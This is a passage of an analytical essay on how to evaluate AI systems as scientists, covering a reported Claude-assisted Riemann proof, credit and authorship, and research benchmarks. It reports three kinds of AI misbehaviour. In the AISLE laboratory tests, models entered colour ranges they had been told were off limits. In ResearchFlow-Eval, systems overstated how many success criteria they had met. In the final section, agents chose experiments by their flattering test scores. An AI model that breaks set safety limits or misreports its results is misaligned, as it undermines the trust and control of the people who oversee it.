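The case is about as strong as it could be on verification, and nearly as strong on novelty. Claude could not have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in its training data, because nobody had one. Mathematicians had also named the problem long in advance, so nobody could accuse the company of choosing one of its successes afterwards and calling it important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, making this point. Earlier results left open the possibility that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. One week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around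 2035.

The proof is weak on King's requirement of faithful communication. Its written version is more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge published only the code and a four-page note. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". King's fuller list of criteria includes whether a discovery improves human understanding, and he would like to test this by whether people can solve problems that they couldn't solve before. That hasn't happened yet with this proof, though mathematicians have had it for only two weeks.

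### What a proof leaves untested

A proof can be checked without an experiment, and Lean will accept or reject the same proof every time. Laboratory results are rarely as clear. When an experiment contradicts a prediction, the hypothesis may be wrong, or there may be a problem with the sample, the instrument or the analysis. King thinks an AI scientist must be able to tell whether the theory or the experiment failed, which the work on the Riemann hypothesis did not require.

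Some evidence suggests that current models lack it. 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes a test called AI Scientists' Last Exam, or AISLE. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google directed 4,079 real experiments at two automated laboratories, with tasks such as matching a colour or adjusting a mixture's ingredients. In some experiments, a robot meant to dispense a fixed volume of liquid gradually became inaccurate. A human technician would normally notice this and recalibrate the robot. The models adjusted their later instructions to compensate, but they showed little ability to recognise that the equipment was at fault or to ask for a calibration.

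GPT-5.5 scored highest overall among the models that completed all the laboratory tests, with 41.19 out of 100. No model met all the safety requirements. In the colour task, the testers told the models in advance which ranges of colour were off limits, and nearly every model went into them anyway to get closer to the target. King holds that a correct result doesn't excuse breaking a safety rule, so he would count such a run as a failure even if the final colour were perfect.

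The AISLE results show why we can't infer laboratory skill from even spectacular success in mathematics. They don't show that a newer model would fail at real laboratory research, because the tasks are simple and come from only two sites, and GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's best model.

Breadth is untested for a similar reason. Hundreds of new theorems cover many branches of mathematics, but all of them are verified by proof, and a system that produced them might be unable to work out why a survey gave a strange result. Supporters of the new-discovery view could answer this objection by requiring discoveries in several sciences, and King does want evidence that an ability transfers to new fields and instruments.

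### Who made the discovery

The Riemann proof also shows how hard it is to establish that the decisive idea came from the machine. Most of the evidence is Alpöge's letter, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. Alpöge writes that he planned to combine two ideas that worked in a "toy setting", a simplified version of the problem. He says he then guided the work to the right situation in the full problem, and from there "Claude far outpaced me".

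He gives one example. The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which settled a version of the problem for functions instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point. Mathematicians can find this by differentiating the function, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of √X theta lifts to study the primes up to X, which means a thousand in a row for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

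If the letter is accurate, Claude did much more than fill in details. But its author works for the company that sells Claude, and outsiders can't yet check his account against the mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the broad argument in the note makes no sense to experts, one of whom takes it seriously only because of the Lean code. The checkers confirm that the proof is correct, but they can't determine which idea was decisive or who had it.

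Marcus (2026) concludes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because the proof took months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. The guidance counts against a high level of autonomy, but it doesn't show that the AI needed it. Similarly, a chess champion who uses a computer to prepare for a match might have won without it.

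Anthropic could help answer this by taking the model as it was before the proof became public, disconnecting it from the internet, and starting it several times from different points in Alpöge's notes. One run would get only the statement of the hypothesis. Another would also get the two ideas from the toy setting, and a third the situation in which Alpöge combined them. If only the third run succeeded, Marcus would have good support for his claim. If the first succeeded, Alpöge's guidance would have been helpful but not essential. This would apply ASI-Bench's method to a real discovery. The experiment wouldn't work with a later model, which might have trained on the published proof.

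Even a perfect record of the conversations between Alpöge and Claude would leave out other contributors. The letter's timeline begins with OpenAI's 6 October announcement about a "Stepanov determinant", which suggests that a rival company's AI supplied one of the starting points. One specialist cited by Torres says the proof also draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Human scientists also build on earlier work and still get credit for their discoveries, as Einstein did when he used other people's geometry. But a test of SGI has to separate what the system added from what it received.

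Lists of authors don't show how much of the work an AI did on its own, because AI companies credit authors differently. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has published its recent mathematical results under the company's name, without naming any people. Anthropic credits papers to Claude. Google DeepMind still names its researchers and their academic partners. A paper by "Claude" may therefore have involved more human guidance than one by "OpenAI", and a paper with dozens of human authors may report work that an AI mostly did.

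Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026, which states that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not automated systems. David Holmes, who helped write it, explains that authorship has always combined having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and being able to answer questions about the work. An AI can do some of these but not all. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, pointed to a case that does not fit the declaration well. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model used difficult mathematics developed by humans, but Gowers thinks no human should get credit for the solution itself.

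These positions can be reconciled. Responsibility has to lie with someone who can correct a mistake or suffer for it, so a journal may reasonably insist on a human author. SGI concerns who did the intellectual work, which a machine can do without being responsible for anything. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, mentions a dispute over credit for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. That dispute would therefore matter to a test of SGI only as far as it revealed who contributed which ideas.

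Good records are becoming more important as AI spreads. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, and the share that used it is probably higher. Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, requires a human contributor to take responsibility for each paper and to disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand. Requiring contributors to also say who chose the problem and where the main idea came from would help tests of SGI.

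### One success and many attempts

A discovery shows that a system succeeded once, but to judge its general ability we also need to know how often it tried. Suppose a system has a one in a thousand chance of solving each problem of a certain kind. If its developers run it on 5,000 of them, they have a better than 99% chance of at least one success. If they publish only the successes, the system will look far more capable than it is. OpenAI's 377 results would be stronger evidence of general ability if its model had attempted 500 problems than if it had attempted 50,000.

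机器之心 reports that Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours for an Anthropic project that could eventually lead to treatments for toxins. After filtering, a laboratory tested 211 of them, and 17 bound to their target well enough to meet a standard set in advance. That is 8% of the designs tested, but only about one in 19,000 of those generated. Neither figure shows how much skill was involved. Claude added little except speed if an older method would also get 17 hits from 211 tests, but its designs or filtering must have been much better if the older method would get only one. King asks for this kind of comparison with people, random search and other programs.

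A discovery is no less real because it took a vast search to find. Human science is also a vast search, in which many thousands of laboratories try ideas that mostly fail, and a drug that cures a disease is no less valuable to the patient because many candidates failed before it. But SGI is defined by how proficient the searcher is. A system that needs 19,000 guesses is useful if a computer can discard most of them, but not if each guess takes a month in the laboratory.

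Large searches also produce false discoveries. If a system tests 1,000 false hypotheses and accepts any result that chance would produce only 5% of the time, it will "confirm" about 50 of them. A second laboratory that tests those 50 by the same standard will reject all but two or three. Supporters of the new-discovery view are therefore right to insist on independent checks, which become more important as AI systems test more hypotheses.

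Failures also belong in the record, but they are rarely included. One exception is Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, which reported in August 2026 that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. A test that counted only completed discoveries would have recorded a failure in August and a success in November, and it would have ignored the August evidence of how close the system had come.

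King would keep negative findings because he notes that they show where a method stops working and save others from repeating the attempt, provided it was good enough to have succeeded. An AI system could easily log everything it tries, so the main obstacle is that its owners may not want to publish the log, especially if they are selling the model.

Judging an AI only by its new discoveries is also slow. Even in mathematics, where a computer checked the Riemann proof in a day, official recognition takes much longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the problem as unsolved, according to 澎湃科技's *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese news report. A proof must be published and then withstand at least two years of scrutiny before the institute considers awarding its million-dollar prize. That rule made sense when only human readers could find the errors in a proof, and the delay is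 no reason to doubt the Riemann proof.

In medicine the delay is unavoidable, because diseases that develop over years take years to study. But developers replace their models every few months. By the time a clinical trial could establish whether ripasudil protects patients' sight, the version of Robin that proposed it would be long out of use, and we would learn little from the trial about the systems that had replaced it.

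## Do separate skills add up to an investigation?

Testing a system one stage at a time is much quicker than waiting for a discovery, but it is only useful if good marks on separate stages are evidence that the system can run a whole study. Supporters of the stages view have to assume this. Supporters of the other three views judge finished pieces of work, so they don't depend on this assumption.

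### A chain of five stages

A system can do well at each stage of an investigation and still fail most investigations, because errors compound across stages as they do across steps of reasoning. If it succeeds at each of five independent stages 80% of the time, and all five have to go right, it completes about 33% of investigations (0.8⁵).

Now suppose the system notices half of its failures and retries those stages once. Out of 100 attempts at a stage, 80 succeed, 10 fail unnoticed, and 10 get a second try, of which 8 succeed. The success rate per stage is then 88%, and the chance of completing all five stages is 0.88⁵, or about 53%.

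Noticing failures helps more than retrying many times. If the system could retry as often as it liked but noticed only half of its failures, it would complete about 55% of its projects. If it noticed every failure and retried only once, it would complete 82%. A system with a 70% success rate per stage would complete 62% if it noticed every failure and retried once, almost twice as many as a system with an 80% rate that noticed none. A test that counted only first attempts would wrongly rank the second system higher.

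Real stages may not be independent. If a system failed all five stages on the same fifth of its projects, perhaps because they were in a field it didn't understand, it would complete the other 80%. If its failures were spread out so that every project had exactly one, it would complete none. Marks of 80% at every stage are therefore compatible with any completion rate from 0% to 80%. A second try also has an 80% chance only if the first failure was bad luck, and a system that lacks the necessary skill will probably fail again. (SGI-Bench's scores can't be multiplied in this way at all, since some of them aren't success rates.)

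### The same stages alone and together

Two research teams have compared stages done separately with the same stages done as one project. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, divided an analysis of fruit fly experiments into seven stages. In these experiments, scientists control nerve cells with light and film how the flies walk. The first stage is tracking the flies in the video, and the last is testing statistically whether the light changed how long their feet stay on the ground.

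Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 passed the last stage when given correct inputs, but no agent that had to do the whole analysis passed it. The arithmetic partly explains this, because no agent could track the flies well enough even as a separate task.

Agents also did worse at three of the middle stages in the full analysis than when they did each stage separately. Inherited errors can't explain this, because Horstmann and colleagues judged these stages without relying on the agents' earlier results. The agents seem to have done worse because each stage was now part of a longer job, so multiplying their separate scores would have overestimated their performance on the full analysis. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may cope better with long jobs.

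Each agent tried each task three times, and in 73% of cases it passed or failed all three. Many of the failures were therefore probably not bad luck, so a simple retry helps less than in the arithmetic above.

In *ResearchFlow-Eval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. The agents had to work out an animal's or a person's movements from electrical recordings of the brain. In one version, they did all seven stages, building on their own earlier work. In the other, they began each stage with what a published paper had produced up to that point. The general-purpose agents scored higher overall with the paper's materials in every run, so some of their difficulty with the full project came from their own earlier mistakes.

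All nine systems were better at planning the research than at carrying it out. In the published stage scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got about 75 out of 100 for planning and 56 for the experiments. But these results come from only one project, and another field might have a different weak stage.

### Noticing one's own mistakes

Jiang and colleagues also measured how well the systems judged their own progress. The project required ten claims, and the testers had set a success criterion for each in advance. In the first round of runs, systems reported meeting as many as eight, but none had met more than four. Systems rarely met the remaining claims in further attempts. They were therefore weak at both noticing failures and fixing them.

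Checking that a conclusion follows from the results is not enough to catch such failures. On *SCIRIGOR* (2026), a benchmark for open-ended data analysis, GPT-5.6 at a low reasoning setting scored 97.9% for drawing conclusions that matched its own results, but only 47.2% for the results themselves, which were often wrong. The best run on this benchmark scored 62.6% with partial credit and 18.0% when the whole chain of evidence had to hold. In one example from *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got full marks for running a simulation of an optical component but 41.9% for showing that the result supported the paper's claim.

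Having other agents check the work seems to help. The psychology system built by Wehr and colleagues uses more than 50 agents, some of which only review what the others produce. The researchers removed the reviewers from one stage at a time and reran a study three times for each. Without reviewers for the methods, the analysis or the writing, one run in three failed completely. Three runs per stage are too few for a precise estimate, but the failures suggest the reviewers were catching serious errors.

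With its reviewers in place, the system needed about 17 hours of computing for each of its three studies. But people supplied the two cognitive tasks and the questionnaire, launched the data collection, and picked the best versions of some figures. All three studies used the same participants.

Human experts praised the statistics and the coverage of earlier research, but they found errors that the reviewing agents had missed. The first paper did not discuss a significant link in its own table between people's memory errors and how vividly they imagine things. The second treated two perfectly correlated measures as if they were separate. Each stage of the third study produced something reasonable, but the sample size calculation required 566 participants, and the analysis, which reported negligible relationships, used only the 277 usable records from the first study.

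The researchers, some of whom work for the company that owns the system, then reran the third study five times from the same question. All five runs reached the same broad conclusions. This shows the system is consistent, but five analyses of one small sample can all miss the same effect.

### Finding good designs and learning from them

A more demanding test than SGI-Bench would let the results of one experiment affect the choice of the next. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) gives agents a goal, a list of possible designs and a limited number of measurements. An agent requests a batch of measurements, sees the results and chooses the next batch. At the end, it submits a program that predicts how well other designs would perform. The benchmark has six of these campaigns, two each in biology, chemistry and materials science. Five return measurements from published experiments,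 and the sixth uses a simulation from the original study.

An agent has to pass two gates. One, the discovery gate, depends on which designs the agent chose to measure. In a biosensor campaign, for example, 58 of the 677 candidates are good enough to count as hits. The agent can measure 30 candidates and must find at least 21 hits, whereas choosing at random would find two or three.

The learning gate concerns the agent's program, which has to rank designs that the agent could not measure. The score rewards putting the best designs near the top:

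ranking score = sum of (value of each design ÷ log₂(position + 1)) ÷ the same sum for a perfect ranking

A design's value is how far it exceeds a set baseline, and only the top 20 or 100 positions count. A design in first place counts in full, one in third place counts half and one in seventh place counts a third. Suppose three designs are equally good and the rest are worthless. A program that ranks the three first, third and seventh gets 1.83 out of a possible 2.13, or 0.86, which would pass the biosensor campaign's threshold of 0.70. If it ranks them third, seventh and fifteenth, it gets 0.51 and misses the threshold.

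Both gates are necessary because an agent can pass either one without the other. For the biosensors, Wen and Liu tried a simple rule that ignored every measurement. It found enough hits to pass one gate because the published variants followed a pattern, but it failed the other, which required ranking unseen designs.

Ten combinations of model and software tried each campaign three times, and 51 of the 180 attempts passed both gates. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 72% of its attempts, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 67%. Only 5 of the 30 attempts at the hardest campaign, on magnetic alloys, passed. The best alloys in that campaign form two separate groups, and in nine attempts the agent never reached the second.

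Agents passed the discovery gate in 85 attempts (47%) and the learning gate in 80 (44%). If the two were independent, about 21% of attempts would have passed both, but 28% did. Attempts that passed one gate were more likely to pass the other, probably in part because the strongest models were good at both.

For a single model, the separate marks can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 17 gates in its 18 attempts and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 16, but Luna completed five campaigns and Sonnet only two. Sonnet was good at ranking but often poor at choosing what to measure. In one attempt at a campaign on enzymes that cut DNA, it found 195 hits, more than the 190 required, but many were near-copies, so they covered only 142 families of designs when the gate required 175.

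The measurement budget also limits how well agents can recover from early mistakes. In the biosensor campaign, successful agents averaged 70% hits in their first batch. Unsuccessful agents learned from their mistakes but reached that rate only in their third and last batch, when they had too few measurements left to collect 21 hits. A real laboratory with expensive samples would have the same problem.

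This is some of the best evidence so far that a model can run a loop of experiments, but the campaigns still leave out much of an investigation. People chose the goal and listed the candidates, and the agent receives measurements without operating any equipment. Some models may also have been trained on the original papers, although Wen and Liu checked that several simple strategies based on prior knowledge would fail.

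### Reaching a hidden paper's findings

*ResearchClawBench* (2026), the Shanghai laboratory's test of whole projects, gives an agent a research question, related papers and raw data. The agent has to reach the findings of a published paper that it isn't shown. Experts weighted each criterion in the rubrics. On each criterion, a score of 50 means the agent's evidence is as good as the paper's, and a higher score means the agent's is better.

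In one task, an agent uses data on two black holes to look for a hypothetical, very light particle. It has to summarise the data, work out which particle masses the black holes rule out, and use that result to set a limit on how strongly the particles can interact. The criterion for the first step has a weight of 0.2 and the second 0.3, and matching the paper on a criterion scores 50. If the third has the remaining 0.5, an agent that matched the paper on the first two and did nothing on the third would score 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 25. An agent that did all three half as well as the paper would also score 25, although only the second agent attempted the whole investigation.

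The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, averaged 21.5 over the 40 tasks. Taking the highest score that any of 17 language models got on each task gives an average of only 26.5. These models are from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so later ones would probably score higher.

The agents rarely failed to produce a report. More often they processed the data differently from the paper, compared their method with the wrong alternatives or left out the central finding. In a task on the reliability of quantum computers, the agent OpenClaw scored 47 for estimating reliability from measurements and 40 for showing that reliability falls in longer computations. But it never built the model that explains the errors and skipped several checks. Its total was about 27, the highest of any autonomous agent on that task.

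Some of these departures from the paper may have been reasonable, since two good scientists can analyse the same data differently, but that would not excuse a missing explanation. The agents also scored above 70 for professional presentation, but these scores were only weakly related to how much of the science they recovered, so good writing is a poor guide to the rest of the investigation.

### Choosing experiments in AI research

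Models do much better at AI research when the goal is clear and numerical. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) aims to measure how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results, separately from how well it writes code. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. Each of the eight tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, allows 40 hours of computing on one chip.

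Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent, and used the best expert attempt at each task for comparison. The main measure is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needs to reach it

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It was more efficient than the best experts, though with only eight tasks it is hard to say by how much. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's run cost $9,123.

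The researchers also tested whether an AI could combine choosing experiments with writing code. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs as a single agent, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the jobs were split. Unlike in the fruit fly analysis, combining the two skills reduced its performance little, if at all.

A likely reason is that TasteVal scores each of the model's experiments, usually within minutes, so a bad score can alert the model to a mistake it would otherwise have to notice itself. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and the way it was calculated in four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts had been allowed to see their scores, but the fall is consistent with the feedback having helped the model. Horstmann and colleagues likewise found that agents struggled most when they had no set criterion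 and had to judge their own results.

Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. TasteVal gives the model its problem, so a high multiplier doesn't show that the model can find a problem worth solving.

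Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, found models similarly strong on whole projects of this kind. They used AI agents to turn 1,000 AI papers into runnable research problems, often on a smaller scale than the original, and tested models on ten of these problems. When asked to design a method from scratch, the models beat the agents' reproduction of the paper's method in 74% of attempts.

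That seems hard to reconcile with an average of 21.5 on ResearchClawBench, since both tests start from published papers. The models were newer, which explains some of the difference, but the tests also have different goals. A model can beat a paper's accuracy without being able to explain why its own method works, whereas ResearchClawBench also scores the explanation and the supporting checks. Improving a number is therefore good evidence of engineering ability, but weaker evidence of ability in sciences where the explanation is the result.

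### Ideas before and after the work

SGI-Bench and many other tests score an idea before anyone has tried it. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford tested how far such scores can be trusted. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from people. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers did not choose their idea or know where it came from, and they spent an average of 103 hours on it. Other experts, who also didn't know whose ideas they were, reviewed the finished projects.

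| Average rating (1–10) | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI's ideas lost their lead on every measure and ended slightly behind. With so few projects, chance could explain that small final gap, but it is much less likely to explain the larger fall in their ratings.

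The reviewers' comments help explain this result. Reviewers who read only a proposal often assumed the method would work, while those who saw the finished project could see that it hadn't, or that it used too much computing power. The AI also proposed overly ambitious studies. Six of its ideas called for human evaluators, whom the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusion.

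The trial is weak evidence about the ideas of current models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date and all the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models. Its finding about measurement is still useful: an idea's rating before it was carried out was only weakly related to its rating afterwards, so a test that scores only proposals may reward the wrong ideas. *IdeaScientist* (2026) cites several later expert studies which found that more novel ideas can be less feasible.

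Reviewers do not always rate newer agents' proposals above human ones. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), human reviewers rated AI agents' proposals below human ones for soundness, feasibility and expected success. This does not replicate the Stanford trial, because the reviewers were again judging proposals. They also labelled the agents' proposals as AI-written far more often than the human ones, and that suspicion may have lowered some of the ratings.

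A true repeat would be expensive with human researchers, but AI can now carry out the ideas. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol implement ideas from several versions of a small model under identical conditions, so only the ideas differed. On their scale, 0 matches the original paper's method. The small model's median idea scored 41 before the model was trained on the measured results of earlier ideas, and 106 afterward. This suggests the gap Si and colleagues found is not permanent, at least where a computer can test an idea quickly.

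It is less clear whether ideas or execution now hold AI back more. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 economics papers written by AI with 41 human papers from leading journals. The AI papers trailed by 2.23 standard deviations on the quality of their ideas and by 0.90 on execution, and only seven beat the median human paper on both. Jiang and colleagues found that execution was the greater weakness, but they gave the systems the core idea, so the hardest part of planning was already done. Li's figures depend on AI graders, and those that scored ideas were trained on where papers had been published, so they may favour the kinds of questions that leading journals publish.

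### What a stage score can predict

A very low score on an essential stage is informative because a system can't complete more investigations than it gets through that stage. An agent that can't track flies, for instance, won't finish the fly study. This prediction holds only if the system has the same tools in both tests. InternAgent-1.5, for example, doubled its underlying model's score in deep research by adding planning and search.

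High scores at every stage don't reliably predict a successful investigation, because they don't measure whether the system keeps up its standard over a long project or notices that an earlier step went wrong. The skills seem to combine well when something outside the system reports errors quickly, as in TasteVal. Most sciences don't provide such quick feedback. A chemist, for example, may learn only months later that a sample was impure.

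Supporters of the stages view could close part of this gap by testing error detection separately. They could plant a mistake in the materials for some tasks, such as swapped labels in a dataset, and leave the others clean so that a system couldn't score well by objecting to everything. Zhang and Li's altered gene data worked in a similar way. Testers could then use the success rate for each stage and the detection rate for planted errors to calculate how many whole investigations a system should complete, and compare that with how many it does complete. If it completed far fewer, it would have to lack some ability that none of the tests had measured.

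## Must the system reason like a scientist, or only be right?

Testing whether a system notices its own errors makes sense only if its method matters as well as its results. One could argue that the method doesn't matter, because starting from a lucky guess doesn't make a working drug any worse or a machine-checked proof any less valid.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, that the process behind a result determines whether people are justified in believing it. If an agent reaches the right answer while ignoring contrary evidence, nobody knows how reliable it will be on the next problem.

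A single result can be justified even if the system that produced it didn't reason like a scientist. Checking the proof justifies belief in the Riemann hypothesis however Claude found it, and a second laboratory can confirm that a drug works. But SGI is an ability, so a test of it has to support predictions about results that nobody has checked yet. Suppose 95 of every 100 experiments turn out as the textbooks predict. A system that ignores its data and repeats the textbook will be right 95% of the time, but it will miss the discoveries in the other five experiments.

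A long enough record of success could make up for not knowing how a system reached its answers. But a system that fails one time in seven still has about a 5% chance of solving 20 problems in a row. Outside mathematics, confirming 20 discoveries could take years, so testers have good reason to also look at how the system uses evidence.

### Prediction and insight in EurekaBench

A theory can predict well and still be wrong about what is going on. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre, yet it predicted the positions of the planets quite well for over a thousand years. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores prediction separately from understanding.

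Their benchmark, from October 2026, has 26 tasks: ten in neuroscience, seven in astrophysics, three each in plasma physics and computer science, two in geophysics and one in chemistry. Ten scientists helped build them from problems that are only partly solved. Each task starts with an observation that puzzled the experts. The agent has four hours to experiment, usually in a simulator, and must submit an explanation of the mechanism, a program that makes predictions from it, and a log of its experiments. It can search the web but can't open the papers behind the task.

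The benchmark has three measures. The constraint tests check whether the mechanism contradicts basic assumptions of the field. Predictive accuracy is how well the program predicts data that the agent has not seen. The insight score is the share of expert-written questions whose answers follow from the mechanism. There are 306 of these questions across all the tasks. For example, a task on Antarctic ice shelves includes the question of why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched. Two LLM judges decide whether an answer follows from the mechanism. They can run more experiments, but they can't change the mechanism.

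If a mechanism passes every constraint test, its overall score is:

overall score = (prediction points + insight points) ÷ (number of prediction criteria + number of insight questions)

If it fails even one, the score is 0. Suppose a task has three prediction criteria and nine insight questions. An agent that earns 2.4 points for prediction and answers three of the questions scores 5.4/12, or 45%.

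| System | Predictive accuracy | Insight | Tasks with a failed constraint | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 | 29.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 | 14.6% |
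| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 | 12.9% |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 | 63.7% |

On average, the best two agents finished just behind human scientists at prediction, although Geng and colleagues write in their abstract that agents surpassed the scientists. The agents were far behind on insight. Accuracy was also a poor guide to insight. When two agents differed on both measures, the more accurate one had the lower insight score about 40% of the time.

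The comparison with people probably exaggerates the gap. "Human scientists" here means the existing research on each problem, which took much longer than four hours. The experts also drew some of the insight questions from that research, which gave the human solutions an advantage. An agent earned nothing for an insight not on the list. A fairer comparison would give researchers new to the problem the same four hours and the same simulator. The failed constraints are harder to excuse, since they concern assumptions the experts consider common sense.

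### Same reactor, different power

One plasma physics task concerns ARC, a design for a tokamak, which is a doughnut-shaped fusion reactor that holds very hot gas (plasma) in a magnetic field. Researchers use models to simulate how turbulence carries heat and particles through the plasma. The agent has to find out why two of these models can agree on how well the plasma holds its energy but differ by a factor of two in the fusion power they predict.

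Fusion power depends on where the heat and the particles end up, because it rises roughly with the square of the pressure. Suppose a plasma has two regions of equal size. If the pressure is 2 in both, the power is 4 + 4 = 8. If the pressure is 3 in the centre and 1 at the edge, the total energy is the same, but the power is 9 + 1 = 10. Turbulence shapes this distribution, so two models of turbulence can predict the same energy but different power. Someone who understands this can ask what would happen in a larger reactor or a stronger magnetic field. A formula fitted to past simulations might match them just as well, but that would be no reason to trust it under those new conditions.

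GPT-6 Astra found part of the explanation. It doubled the inward drift of particles in one experiment and halved their rate of diffusion in another. Both changes produced the same density and power, so the ratio of drift to diffusion was what mattered. But it never explored whether a different kind of turbulence could improve the reactor's performance. Claude Fable 5.1 suspected that one of its results was an artefact of a minimum value in the simulation, but didn't lower the minimum to check. A fusion expert preferred its submission to the others they had reviewed, but considered it closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

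The agents' aims may explain some of the shortfall. When Geng and colleagues told Claude Fable 5.1 that a good mechanism should also open up new research, insight contributed 7.9 points more to its overall score on this task. Giving it the insight questions in advance added 15.8 points. The model could support more insights than it looked for on its own, although it also learned from the questions where to look. On the autonomy view, needing such a hint still counts against the model.

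### Whether agents change their minds

An agent's working record can show how it responded to contrary evidence. Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, from simulating molecules to identifying metal ions in a solution. A language model labelled each step in a sample of the records as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment, update or commitment, and marked how the steps depended on one another. Its labels matched human experts' labels about 96% of the time.

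In 68% of the records, the agent obtained evidence but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. Only 26% of the records show the agent revising a belief because the evidence refuted it.

The last figure is less bad than it sounds, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Ignoring evidence also doesn't always lead to failure. Agents ignored evidence more often in routine workflows (82%) than in tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses (60%), yet they did better on the routine workflows. An agent can succeed by following a known procedure without thinking much about the intermediate results. But when identifying unknown ions, it should use each result to decide which chemical to add next. Even the best agent scored below 60% on the hardest version of that task.

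All three models in the study, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, are now out of date, and newer ones can do better. In a EurekaBench task on how the brain responds to speech, Claude Fable 5.1 found a weaker response to the second reading of a passage and attributed it to repetition. It then played one paragraph three times in a row to a simulated brain and found a stronger response the second time. It withdrew its explanation and attributed the earlier result to the passage's position in the recording. Most of the older models' records lacked this kind of revision, though one example doesn't show how often the newer model does it.

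Developers can also require agents to keep better records. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that makes an agent state a probability for each hypothesis and update it after each test. Without the protocol, the agent collected evidence and moved on but never stated a belief. The protocol makes an investigation easier to check, but it can't ensure that the tests are severe. If a hypothesis the agent rated as likely survives, the agent may have judged it well or tested it too gently.

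### Choosing the flattering result

An agent can also use evidence selectively. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined the second version of The AI Scientist and a similar system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a problem, learning a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, so that neither system could have been trained on it.

Machine learning researchers set aside test data for a final evaluation. If they use this data to choose between methods, the winner's score will be too high. Suppose ten methods guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions. Each should get about 50 right, but the best of the ten will typically get about 58.

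The researchers gave each system's selection step five finished experiments and asked which was best. When the results on training and test data agreed, The AI Scientist chose the top experiment 82% of the time and never chose the bottom one. The researchers then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist chose that experiment 49% of the time, and Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time, up from 1% before the swap.

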